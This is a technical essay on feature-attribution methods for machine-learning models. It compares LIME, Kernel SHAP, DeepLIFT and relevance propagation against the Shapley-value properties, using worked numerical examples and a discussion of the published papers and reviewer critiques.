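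The violation is small. For each unit of interaction between fever and cough, the ignored feature gets 0.008, while fever and cough get 0.77 each. With ten features, the ignored feature gets about 0.0013 per unit, although up to 36 pairs among the other nine could each add to this.

Adding eye colour also changed fever's credit from −2.99 to −1.15, because the kernel depends on the number of features. None of the three properties rules this out, since each applies to a fixed set of features. The Shapley values for fever and cough would have stayed at 1.

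### LIME for tables of data

For tabular data, LIME defines presence differently. It usually divides each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the data. A feature counts as present if the sampled value falls in the same bin as the value being explained.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived LIME's coefficients for a linear model. Each coefficient tends towards the feature's slope times a factor that depends on the boxes and the kernel width. They tested this on the model $10x_1-10x_2$, which ignores eight of its ten features. The coefficients were about 11.4 for $x_1$, −4.1 for $x_2$ and 0 for the others, apart from sampling noise. When they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the coefficient for $x_2$ became zero, although the feature's slope was still −10.

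Local accuracy fails here even though the model has no interactions. The simplified input of all ones stands for a box of inputs around $x$, which violates the requirement $h_x(x')=x$ before the regression starts. The explanation therefore predicts a weighted average of the outputs in that box instead of $f(x)$. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the error is generally not zero, however many samples LIME takes.

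Their analysis measures distance between the actual inputs, but they note that the default software measures it between the vectors of zeros and ones. The squared distance is then the number of features outside their boxes, and each such feature multiplies the weight by the same factor. The default kernel for tables therefore keeps consistency in large samples, provided that $f_x(S)$ means the average output when the features in $S$ stay in their boxes.

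A second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), studies the default version. It finds that for linear models LIME ignores unused features, as one would hope. But for models that divide the inputs into regions, such as decision trees, it finds artefacts that could mislead users.

### Sampling and penalties

In practice, LIME fits its explanations to random samples, and this alone can break symmetry. Suppose LIME draws eight samples for the sickness score and weights them equally. On average each combination of symptoms would come up twice, but this time fever alone comes up once and cough alone three times. The regression then gives fever −0.14 and cough 2.14, although the two symptoms are interchangeable. Another run might give fever the larger coefficient. Consistency still holds if we use the same eight samples for two models, because each coefficient is a weighted average of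 marginal contributions, with the same weights for both models.

More samples reduce the noise, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. Garreau and Mardaoui's guarantee requires a sample size that grows with the seventh power of the number of patches and contains the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$. At the default width this factor is $e^{64}$, or about $6\times10^{27}$. In practice LIME needs far fewer samples. Five runs on an image of a handwritten digit, with 1,000 samples each, gave coefficients close to the predicted ones.

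The ridge penalty changes the coefficients very little if there are many samples. With 1,000 equally weighted samples of the sickness score and the default penalty of 1, it multiplies them by 250/251 (if it doesn't apply to the constant). The factor is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect consistency.

Feature selection can make the original LIME algorithm violate consistency, even with just two features, no interaction and no sampling error. Take a model in which fever always adds 3 to the score and cough always adds 2, and let $K=1$. With equal weights, the lasso keeps only fever, so fever gets 3 and cough gets 0. If we change the model so that fever adds only 1, the lasso keeps cough instead. Cough's credit then rises from 0 to 2, although its marginal contributions haven't changed. The explanation of the first model also violates local accuracy. Its constant is 1, the average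 effect of the omitted cough, so it predicts 4 instead of 5.

### The Shapley kernel

Lundberg and Lee kept LIME's regression but changed the weights. Their Theorem 2 removes the penalty and uses the kernel

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present. The solution of the regression is then the Shapley value. They called the resulting method Kernel SHAP.

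The denominator is zero when no features or all features are present, so these two cases have infinite weight. The explanation must match the model exactly in both cases, which gives $\phi_0=f_x(\varnothing)$ and makes $\phi_0$ and the feature attributions sum to $f(x)$. The infinite weights therefore impose local accuracy. Software can avoid them by using these two equations to eliminate two unknowns.

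For the sickness score, the constant must be 0 and the attributions must sum to 2. The two remaining cases, fever alone and cough alone, have equal weight, so the regression minimises

$$(5-\phi_{\text{fever}})^2+(5-\phi_{\text{cough}})^2.$$

The best choice is 1 and 1, the Shapley values. The earlier formula gives the same values, because as $w_0$ and $w_2$ grow together, the errors at those two points shrink to zero and $\lambda$ is 1/2.

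With more features, the weights in the middle matter too. Moving a little credit from feature $j$ to feature $i$ changes the explanation only for subsets that contain exactly one of them. At the minimum, such a transfer can't reduce the error, which gives

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\frac{\sum_T\pi(|T|+1)\,\bigl[f_x(T\cup\{i\})-f_x(T\cup\{j\})\bigr]}{\sum_T\pi(|T|+1)},$$

where $T$ ranges over the subsets that contain neither feature and $\pi(s)$ is the weight of a subset of size $s$. So the gap between two attributions is an average of how much more $i$ adds than $j$.

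The Shapley value also has a gap of this form. Its formula gives every size of $T$ the same total weight, divided equally among the $\binom{M-2}{t}$ subsets of size $t$, so the kernel must be proportional to $1/\binom{M-2}{t}$ at size $t+1$. The Shapley kernel meets this condition because $\pi(t+1)\binom{M-2}{t}=1/M$ for every $t$. The gaps and the total together determine all the attributions, which proves the theorem. The proportionality condition also means that, apart from a common factor, no other kernel based only on the number of features would work for every model.

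Matching the model's output on the empty and full feature sets doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose a model with four features outputs 1 when the first three are all present and 0 otherwise, ignoring the fourth. If the explanation must match the model on those two sets but all other subsets get equal weight, the first three features get 5/16 each and the fourth gets 1/16. These attributions sum to the correct total, but they violate consistency. The fourth feature would get 0 in a model that always outputs 0, and since it has no effect in either model, its attribution should be the same in both. The Shapley kernel instead gives each subset of one, two or three features a weight of 1/4, 1/8 or 1/4 respectively, and the attributions become 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0.

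### Who proved it?

Charnes and colleagues obtained the Shapley value from a constrained least-squares problem in 1988, before SHAP, and Lundberg and Lee credit them in a footnote.

In the first preprint, Lundberg and Lee said they had proved Theorem 2 for up to 10 features and checked it on thousands of random models with more features. A conference reviewer questioned the computer check. For a given number of features, both the regression and the Shapley formula are linear in the model's outputs, so it is enough to compare their coefficients. The code instead compared the attributions for particular models, and the function that generated those models was missing. Comparing attributions proves the result only if every other model is a linear combination of the models tested.

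Van Batenburg found a gap in the later proof as well. Lundberg and Lee replaced the infinite weights with a finite number, solved the regression, and let that number grow. They assumed that the limit of these solutions solves the problem with infinite weights, which isn't always true of minimisation problems. Van Batenburg avoids the limit by imposing the two exact matches from the start. He then uses matrix algebra to solve the remaining regression for any number of features and shows that the solution is a minimum.

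He replaces $M$ in the kernel with the number of ones in $x'$, as in the corrected Shapley formula. The regression then doesn't determine the attributions of absent features, so missingness is needed to set them to zero.

Calculating Shapley values exactly would require the model's output for every subset, so Kernel SHAP samples subsets, as LIME does. Van Batenburg estimates that computing one exact Shapley value for a picture of a guitar would take at least 300 years. The approximation took about ten minutes for the whole figure.

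Sampling affects both methods, but only Kernel SHAP's estimates approach the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee compared the methods on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of its 100, with 200 runs at each sample size. They found that LIME's values could differ significantly from the SHAP values.

### A good fit or an exact sum?

LIME's defenders can answer that it was never meant to satisfy local accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues asked for *local fidelity*, which requires an explanation to reflect how the model behaves near the input. They accepted that a linear explanation might fit badly if the model is very non-linear there, and suggested showing users a measure of the fit. Garreau and von Luxburg likewise say that LIME aims to make a prediction interpretable rather than to reproduce it accurately, and that the size of the error hints at how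 far to trust the explanation.

Requiring an exact sum can also make the overall fit worse. On the sickness score, LIME with equal weights misses each of the four outputs by 2, for a total squared error of 16, compared with 32 for the Shapley values. Someone who wants to know roughly how the score responds to symptoms, and doesn't need to divide up the 2 points, could reasonably prefer LIME's explanation.

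Some uses of an explanation don't require its coefficients to sum to the model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them labelled "Atheism". This was enough to show that the classifier had learned something useless.

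This defence is weaker for the choice of kernel. Fidelity near the input means little unless "near" is defined, and on the sickness score that choice changes fever's credit from 1 to −2.99. Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled way to set the kernel width for tabular data. The Shapley kernel removes this choice, but it isn't local in LIME's sense. With 15 features, it gives a subset with one feature present the same weight as a subset with one feature missing, and 1,716 times the weight of a subset with seven features present.

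## Which of the properties do DeepLIFT and relevance propagation break?

DeepLIFT satisfies local accuracy and missingness but violates consistency and symmetry. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a family of rules, and the common ones all violate consistency. They satisfy local accuracy only under conditions that many networks don't meet.

Both methods work through a neural network one neuron at a time. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the *bias*, and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's *activation*. In most of the examples below, this function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

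### How DeepLIFT works

A method that uses slopes, or that removes one feature at a time, can give no credit to features that together change the output. For example, suppose a network outputs $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$ and the input is (1, 1). The output is 1, compared with 0 when both features are 0. But the slope at (1, 1) is zero for both features, and setting just one of them to 0 leaves the output at 1.

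*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) addresses this by comparing the input with a *reference input* that the user chooses. For handwritten digits, the paper uses an image of zeros, which is the background. For DNA, it uses either the typical frequencies of the four letters or an average of the results over several shuffled sequences. Running the network on the reference input gives each neuron a reference activation, and $\Delta$ is the difference between an actual value and its reference.

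DeepLIFT then works backwards from the output. For each step it calculates a *multiplier*, which is like a slope but covers the whole distance from the reference value to the actual one. Two rules are enough for a simple network:

- *Linear rule*: in a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight.
- *Rescale rule*: for a function of one input, such as ReLU, the multiplier is $\Delta y/\Delta x$, the change in the output divided by the change in the input.

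DeepLIFT combines multipliers the way the chain rule combines slopes, multiplying them along each path through the network and adding the results over all paths. A feature's attribution is its combined multiplier times $\Delta x_i$. In the example, going from the input to the reference (0, 0) lowers the sum inside the ReLU from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is ½. Each feature gets an attribution of ½, which is also its Shapley value.

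Each step divides the whole change in a neuron's output among its inputs, so the attributions sum to $f(x)-f(r)$, where $r$ is the reference input. Shrikumar and colleagues call this *summation-to-delta*, and it is local accuracy with $\phi_0=f(r)$. Missingness also holds, because an absent feature has its reference value, so its $\Delta x_i$ is 0.

The sum of the credits need not match the output the user cares about, though. Suppose a network computes a probability by applying the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, to $x_1+x_2$. With a reference of (0, 0), the probability starts at 0.5. At (100, 0), $x_1$ gets a credit of 0.5, but at (100, 100) it gets only 0.25, because the same rise is split between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading and recommend explaining $x_1+x_2$ itself, which gives $x_1$ a credit of 100 in both cases. Local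 accuracy then holds for $x_1+x_2$ but not for the probability.

### Two networks for one function

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, constructed two networks that compute the same function:

$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),\qquad B=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

If $x_1$ is less than 1, both output 0. Otherwise $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)$, so the outputs are again the same.

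For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), both networks output 0 with neither feature present, 2 with $x_1$ alone, 0 with $x_2$ alone and 1 with both. The Shapley values are therefore 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$ in both networks.

For $A$, the Rescale rule gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$. The sum entering the final ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while the output rises by 1, from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is ½. The rule multiplies this by each input's contribution to the rise in the sum, which is 3 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$.

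In $B$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)$ rises from 0 to 2 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1. The input and output of the final ReLU both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The attributions are 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$.

The two networks agree on every simplified input, so a consistent method must give them the same attributions. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives them different attributions, so it is inconsistent.

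The attributions differ because the networks subtract the 1 at different points. In $B$, the subtraction happens in a neuron that only $x_1$ feeds into, so it reduces only $x_1$'s credit, from 3 to 2. In $A$, it happens in the final neuron, where the Rescale rule halves the credit of both features.

Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the chain rule not holding for slopes taken over finite distances. But the formula they give to show this describes a single chain of functions, where the differences cancel and the chain rule does hold. The rule fails only when a neuron combines several inputs, as the final neuron does here.

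This can lead DeepLIFT to give credit to features that have no effect. A larger network that outputs $A-B$ always outputs 0, so neither feature affects it. But DeepLIFT subtracts the attributions for $B$ from those for $A$, so the Rescale rule gives $x_1$ a credit of −0.5 and $x_2$ a credit of 0.5, which add up to the correct total of 0.

Differences like the one between $A$ and $B$ could arise by accident. Sundararajan and colleagues note that if several sets of weights give the same function, training may end at any of them, depending on factors such as the initial weights. Their method, integrated gradients, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

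### Does RevealCancel repair DeepLIFT?

Shrikumar and colleagues knew that the Rescale rule could mislead. Their example is a network that computes the smaller of two numbers as $x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives $x_1$ nothing and $x_2$ the whole output of 1. But the output is 0 unless both features are present, so the two are interchangeable and symmetry requires ½ each.

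Their second rule, *RevealCancel*, treats the increases and decreases in a neuron's input separately. Let $\Delta x^+$ be the sum of the positive contributions to the input of a function $f$, and $\Delta x^-$ the sum of the negative ones. The positive part then gets

$$\Delta y^+=\tfrac12\bigl[f(x^0+\Delta x^+)-f(x^0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f(x^0+\Delta x^-+\Delta x^+)-f(x^0+\Delta x^-)\bigr],$$

where $x^0$ is the reference value. The formula for the negative part is the same with the signs exchanged. These are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the increases and the decreases. For the minimum of 3 and 1, the rule gives each feature ½, as it should.

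RevealCancel also gives the same attributions for $A$ and $B$, so that pair of networks can't show that it is inconsistent. Another pair can. The functions $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-1)$ are equal everywhere, and at (3, 1) they have the same set function as $A$ and $B$. A consistent method must therefore treat all four networks alike:

| Network | Shapley values | Rescale | RevealCancel |
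|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-1)$ | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-1)$ | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.25, −0.25 |

In the last network, RevealCancel divides the inner ReLU's rise of 2 into 2.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. The outer ReLU reduces this rise to 1, which halves both credits.

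RevealCancel doesn't guarantee symmetry either. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$ outputs 1 for the input (2, 1) and 0 if either feature is set to 0, so the features are interchangeable. Both increase the sum, so RevealCancel puts them in the same group and divides the credit in proportion to their sizes, giving ⅔ to $x_1$ and ⅓ to $x_2$. The Rescale rule gives the same split.

So Lundberg and Lee were right that DeepLIFT is inconsistent, but it takes pairs of networks like these to prove it.

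Rescale can be the better rule, even though RevealCancel approximates the Shapley value more closely. At the input (3, 3), network $A$ outputs 0, the same as at the reference. Rescale gives both features 0, while RevealCancel and the Shapley value give them 1 and −1. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the zeros if an inactive neuron is only responding to noise. A reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's NIPS 2017 paper made a similar point about a neuron that detects a pattern in an image. If the pattern is absent, a person might say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP can still assign credit to the pixels that resemble it.

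In the DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on artificial DNA sequences to recognise, among other things, when two short patterns both occurred. The Rescale rule occasionally missed one of the patterns, as it does with the minimum of two numbers. Using RevealCancel in every layer added noise, and the best results came from using it only in the last hidden layer and the Rescale rule in the earlier ones. For handwritten digits, however, replacing RevealCancel with the Rescale rule in various layers made the results worse. Someone who uses DeepLIFT therefore has to choose a rule for each layer as well as a reference input.

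### Chaining Shapley values: Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee proposed making DeepLIFT's rules less arbitrary by computing Shapley values for each small component of a network and passing them backwards with DeepLIFT's chain rule. They called this *Deep SHAP* and used the average input as the reference.

For many networks, including those that consist only of weighted sums and ReLUs, Deep SHAP is the same as DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. In a weighted sum, the Shapley value of an input is its weight times its change, as under the Linear rule. If a function has only one input, that input gets the whole change in the output, as under the Rescale rule. When the average input is (0, 0), Deep SHAP gives different attributions for $A$ and $B$, so it is inconsistent.

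For a component that outputs the largest of its inputs, the 2016 version of DeepLIFT gives that input all the credit. For the maximum of 3 and 1, with references of 0, it gives 3 and 0, while the Shapley values are 2.5 and 0.5. The profit-sharing task in Lundberg and Lee's user study tested this difference. Deep SHAP gives the Shapley values if the network computes the maximum directly, but it gives 3 and 0 if the network computes the same maximum as $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$.

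Larger components can make the attributions more accurate. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) compares the two DeepLIFT rules by the size of the components they explain. The Rescale rule explains a ReLU on its own and then passes the credit back through the weighted sum. RevealCancel explains the ReLU together with the sum, after dividing the sum's inputs into two groups. In network $B$, treating the final ReLU and its sum as one component would give the correct attributions of 1.5 and −0.5.

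Even when every neuron's Shapley values are exact, chaining them can give the wrong values for the whole network. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-1)$, the inner neuron's Shapley values are exactly 2.5 and −0.5, and the outer neuron has only one input, so its attribution is exact too. Chaining them gives 1.25 and −0.25, but the network's Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5.

When $x_1$ is added first, the inner neuron rises from 0 to 3, then falls to 2 when $x_2$ is added. The output rises from 0 to 2, then falls to 1. The outer neuron's slope is therefore ⅔ for the first step and 1 for the second, but the chain rule uses a single slope of ½, taken between the reference and the final value. Consistency would require computing the effects of each order through the whole network before averaging over the orders.

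Chen and colleagues therefore describe DeepLIFT as a biased estimate of Shapley values with a fixed baseline, and Deep SHAP as a biased estimate of Shapley values with marginal averages. They discuss two alternatives. Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation tracks uncertainty through the network and had less bias than DeepLIFT in an empirical study. Shapley Explanation Networks restrict the model's design so that its Shapley values are easier to estimate, and these values can be calculated exactly when the network has a single hidden layer.

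The original Deep SHAP also used a single average input as its reference, and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) points out that this is the wrong baseline for a non-linear model. In the earlier example of $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=0$, comparing the input with the average gives the feature no credit, whereas local accuracy requires −⅔. The later version compares the input with each baseline in turn and averages the results, which gives −⅔.

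This corrects the constant but not the chaining, so the new version still gives conflicting attributions for $A$ and $B$ if every baseline is (0, 0). It adds the ability to pass credit through a series of different models, such as a neural network that extracts features from raw data and another model that makes the prediction. It can also explain a model's loss, which measures its error, instead of its output.

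### Relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output $f(x)$ and divide it backwards among the neurons of each layer in turn. The share that a neuron receives is its *relevance*. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and sends it to neuron $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, the basic rule is

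$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\sum_h a_hw_{hj}}\,R_j.$$

Each neuron passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. If its only two inputs contribute 3 and −1, the sum is 2, so they get 3/2 and −1/2 of the relevance. The method needs no reference input, and it works even when the functions in the network have no well-defined slope.

The main requirement of relevance propagation is *conservation*, which means that the relevances in every layer sum to $f(x)$. Bach and colleagues define the method by constraints of this kind rather than by one formula, so many rules qualify. They also show that conservation alone doesn't make an explanation sensible. For example, a rule could divide $f(x)$ in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Whenever $f(x)$ is positive, every input would then count as evidence for the class, even the inputs that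 reduced $f(x)$.

Biases complicate matters because they contribute to a neuron's sum but aren't features. Here are three ways to handle them for the linear model $10+x_1+x_2$ at the input (3, 1), where the output is 14:

| Treatment of the bias | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| include it in the denominator, as if it were an input | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| leave it out of the denominator | 10.5 | 3.5 | none |
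| divide it equally among the features | 8 | 6 | none |

Bach and colleagues use the third treatment in an introductory example. In the second and third rows, the features' relevances sum to 14, so conservation holds without counting the bias. But local accuracy requires the constant to be the output with every feature absent. That output is 10 if absent features are set to zero, so the attributions should sum to 4, which they do only in the first row.

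### One feature is enough

The first treatment fails on a slightly different model. The models $x$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ both output 1 at $x=1$ and 0 at $x=0$. Each has only one feature, so local accuracy gives that feature a credit of 1 in both models at $x=1$.

If the bias stays in the denominator, the basic rule gives $x$ a relevance of 1 in the first model. In the second, $x$ contributes 2 to a sum of 1, so it gets a relevance of 2 and the bias gets −1. These relevances add up to 1 only if the bias is included. Local accuracy fails because the constant must be 0, so it can't hold the bias's −1. Consistency fails because $x$ gets different relevances even though its marginal contribution is 1 in both models.

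Leaving the bias out of the denominator solves this problem, since $x$ then gets all the relevance, 1, in both models. But it gives 1.5 and −0.5 for network $A$ and 2 and −1 for network $B$, the same as DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. Keeping the bias in the denominator gives 3 and −1 for both networks, with −1 for the bias. Neither version is consistent, because each fails a test that the other passes.

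The version with biases can't distinguish $A$ from $B$ because, in a network that uses only ReLUs and maxima, it multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) proves this by working back from the output. With the bias included, the denominator for an active neuron is its own activation, which cancels the activation in that neuron's relevance. This leaves only $a_i$ and the product of the weights along each active path. The sum of these products is the slope.

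This method, *gradient × input*, depends only on the function the network computes, so it satisfies implementation invariance wherever the gradient exists. Sundararajan and colleagues claim that relevance propagation violates implementation invariance, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) repeat the claim in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. The claim is true if the denominator omits the bias, but false for ReLU networks if the denominator includes it.

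Multiplying by the input also means that a feature with the value 0 never gets any relevance. In an image of a handwritten 1, part of the evidence is the absence of the horizontal bar that would make it a 7. If the background is coded as 0, the basic rule can't assign relevance to those blank pixels. In one experiment, Bach and colleagues coded the background as −1 and the ink as 1 so that both could count as evidence.

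### Rules for clearer pictures

In practice, people often modify the basic rule, partly because its denominator can be close to zero. There are three common modifications:

- The *epsilon rule* adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum.
- The *gamma rule* increases positive weights by a factor of $1+\gamma$ before dividing up the relevance.
- The *alpha-beta rule* divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions. The positive ones share $\alpha$ times the relevance and the negative ones share $-\beta$ times, with $\alpha-\beta=1$.

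All three can break consistency even in a model without ReLUs. The table compares two models at (3, 1), one that returns $x_1-x_2$ and one that returns $x_1$. Adding $x_1$ always raises the output by 3 in both models, so consistency requires $x_1$ to get the same attribution in both.

| Rule | $x_1$ in $x_1-x_2$ | $x_2$ in $x_1-x_2$ | $x_1$ in the model $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic | 3 | −1 | 3 |
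| epsilon, with $\varepsilon=1$ | 2 | −0.67 | 2.25 |
| gamma, with $\gamma=1$ | 2.4 | −0.4 | 3 |
| alpha-beta, with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The epsilon rule also breaks conservation, since its relevances for the first model sum to 1.33 instead of 2. A value of $\varepsilon=1$ isn't unusual. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of classifiers for microscope images of tissue, used the epsilon rule with this value for the last layer and an alpha-beta rule for the earlier ones.

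Kindermans and colleagues justify the choice of rule without appealing to the three properties. They argue that each rule implicitly assumes which patterns in the data are signal and which are noise. The basic rule assumes that there is no noise. When they added noise to images of handwritten digits, its heatmaps got worse, while two rules they proposed were much less affected. On this view, one should choose the rule that makes the most realistic assumption about the data. This is a sensible aim, but their evaluation was preliminary, and they called for tests in which the relevant part of the input is known in advance.

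### Is relevance propagation a special case of DeepLIFT?

Lundberg and Lee cited the first DeepLIFT paper for their claim that relevance propagation is DeepLIFT with zero reference activations. But in that paper, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues said only that the two methods give similar results if all reference activations are zero, which happens when all biases and reference inputs are zero. They added that biases are often not zero in practice.

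The model $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ shows why the condition matters. With a reference input of 0, the sum $2x-1$ has a reference value of −1. At $x=1$, the sum has risen by 2 and the output by 1, so DeepLIFT gives $x$ a credit of 1. If we instead set the sum's reference value to 0, the sum rises by only 1 and the ReLU's multiplier is 1. Under the Linear rule, $x$ still contributes 2 to the sum, so it gets a credit of 2, as it does under the basic rule with the bias included.

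Fixing the reference activations at zero can therefore reproduce relevance propagation, but summation-to-delta no longer holds. Setting $x$ to 0 makes the sum −1, so no input with absent features corresponds to the reference activations. Lundberg and Lee's conclusion that an absent feature is one set to zero therefore does not follow.

The two methods do coincide under stricter conditions:

- DeepLIFT uses the Rescale rule, and relevance propagation uses the basic rule.
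- All biases and reference inputs are zero.
- The function in each neuron maps 0 to 0, as ReLU does. So does the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The sigmoid doesn't, because it maps 0 to 0.5.

If the network uses only ReLUs, both methods are then the same as gradient × input. With other activation functions, they usually aren't. For the model $\tanh(x)$ at $x=2$, both methods give the feature the whole output, about 0.96, but gradient × input gives only 0.14 because the curve is almost flat there. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* gives formal conditions under which such methods are equivalent or only approximately equivalent. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) likewise describes only some variants of DeepLIFT and relevance propagation as approximately gradient-based.

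All three methods can violate consistency even when they agree with each other. ReLU networks without biases can compute both $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and $\min(x_1/3, 2x_2)$, and both functions equal 1 at the input (3, 1). Both output 0 if either feature is set to 0, so they have the same set function, and consistency requires the same attributions for both. But all three methods give all the credit to $x_2$ for the first function and to $x_1$ for the second.

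### Should an explanation depend on the network's internals?

There is a case for letting attributions depend on how a network computes its output. Bach and colleagues wanted relevance to reflect the signals that neurons pass to each other when the network classifies an input. Networks $A$ and $B$ always give the same output but compute it differently, and someone studying how a particular network works may want to know that $B$ subtracts 1 from $x_1$ before $x_2$ has any influence. Consistency is the wrong requirement for this purpose because it rules out any explanation that distinguishes the two networks.

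But an attribution gives only one number per feature, so someone who sees 2 and −1 instead of 1.5 and −0.5 can't tell whether the function is different or only the arrangement of the neurons. The network that computes $A-B$ is a harder case for this defence, because the methods give credit to features that never affect its output. The relevance of the hidden neurons, which these methods also calculate, would be a better way to learn about the network's internals.

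The dependence on internals is more worrying in an audit, because a developer could add a multiple of $A-B$ to a model without changing any of its predictions. Under the Rescale rule, this would move credit from one feature to the other, and a large enough multiple could completely hide a feature's influence. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline would stay the same.

Speed is a stronger argument for DeepLIFT and relevance propagation. Once the network has made its prediction, both need only a single backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, adding the pixels in just one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, and the Shapley value averages over all orders. They also suspect that implausible mixtures of the input and the baseline could distort the results, a problem DeepLIFT avoids.

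## Does satisfying the properties make an attribution right?

LIME and DeepLIFT violate some of the properties, but this is a flaw only if the properties are worth having. Lundberg and Lee tried to show that the properties are worth having, by asking people to divide up credit themselves.

### Sharing five dollars

Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation of a model should agree with the explanations of people who understand it. They gave two tasks to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one, 30 people divided the sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. In the other, 52 people read about three men who earned a dollar for each question that the best of them got right. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, and the participants divided the resulting $5 among them.

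The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Either of the first two men could have earned the first $4 alone, so they split it equally. Only the first man could have earned the fifth dollar. Here are the shares under several rules, taking an absent man's score as 0:

| Rule | First man | Second man | Third man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT's original rule for a maximum | 5 | 0 | 0 |
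| LIME, equal weights | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| LIME, default kernel for images | 1.92 | 0.92 | −0.03 |
| In proportion to the scores | 2.78 | 2.22 | 0 |

Lundberg and Lee found much stronger agreement with SHAP than with the other methods in both tasks. But they report only the most common answer to each task, not how many people gave it. If 12 of the 52 people had chosen 3, 2 and 0 and the other 40 had each given a different answer, the published result would be the same.

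The tasks also don't distinguish the Shapley value from some alternatives. LIME with equal weights gives the same shares as the Shapley value in both tasks, although its constant is wrong (1 instead of 0 for the men). The Banzhaf value also gives the same shares, because the Banzhaf and Shapley values always agree when only two players affect the outcome, as in each of these tasks.

The profit task is more informative than the sickness score task. Dividing the sickness score equally gives the Shapley values, but dividing the profit equally would give the third man $1.67. Someone who answers $3, $2 and $0 has probably noticed that the first two men's efforts overlap.

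But consistency compares two models, so this doesn't test it. A direct test would be to ask the same people how they would split the money if the first man got 10 questions right instead of 5. The second man would still add $4 on his own and nothing once the first man is there, so by consistency he must still get $2. Someone who shares the money in proportion to the scores would raise his share from $2.22 to $2.86. Many people might find that fair, since the group earned more.

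Lundberg and Lee also ran a test that didn't depend on human judgement. They used each method to explain a network that recognises handwritten digits, then to choose which pixels to erase to turn an 8 into a 3. They erased up to 20% of the pixels in each of 20 images and measured the change in the log-odds. Methods closer to the Shapley values did better. This is useful evidence about erasing pixels, but the comparison was slightly uneven because DeepLIFT explained the network's last linear layer while SHAP and LIME explained its final output.

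### What the reviewers disputed

A conference reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's paper thought the two tasks had been chosen to favour SHAP, and called the claim that SHAP values are superior "contentious". The reviewer also raised the earlier objection that when an image filter detects no pattern and does not activate, a person might give every pixel zero credit but SHAP may not.

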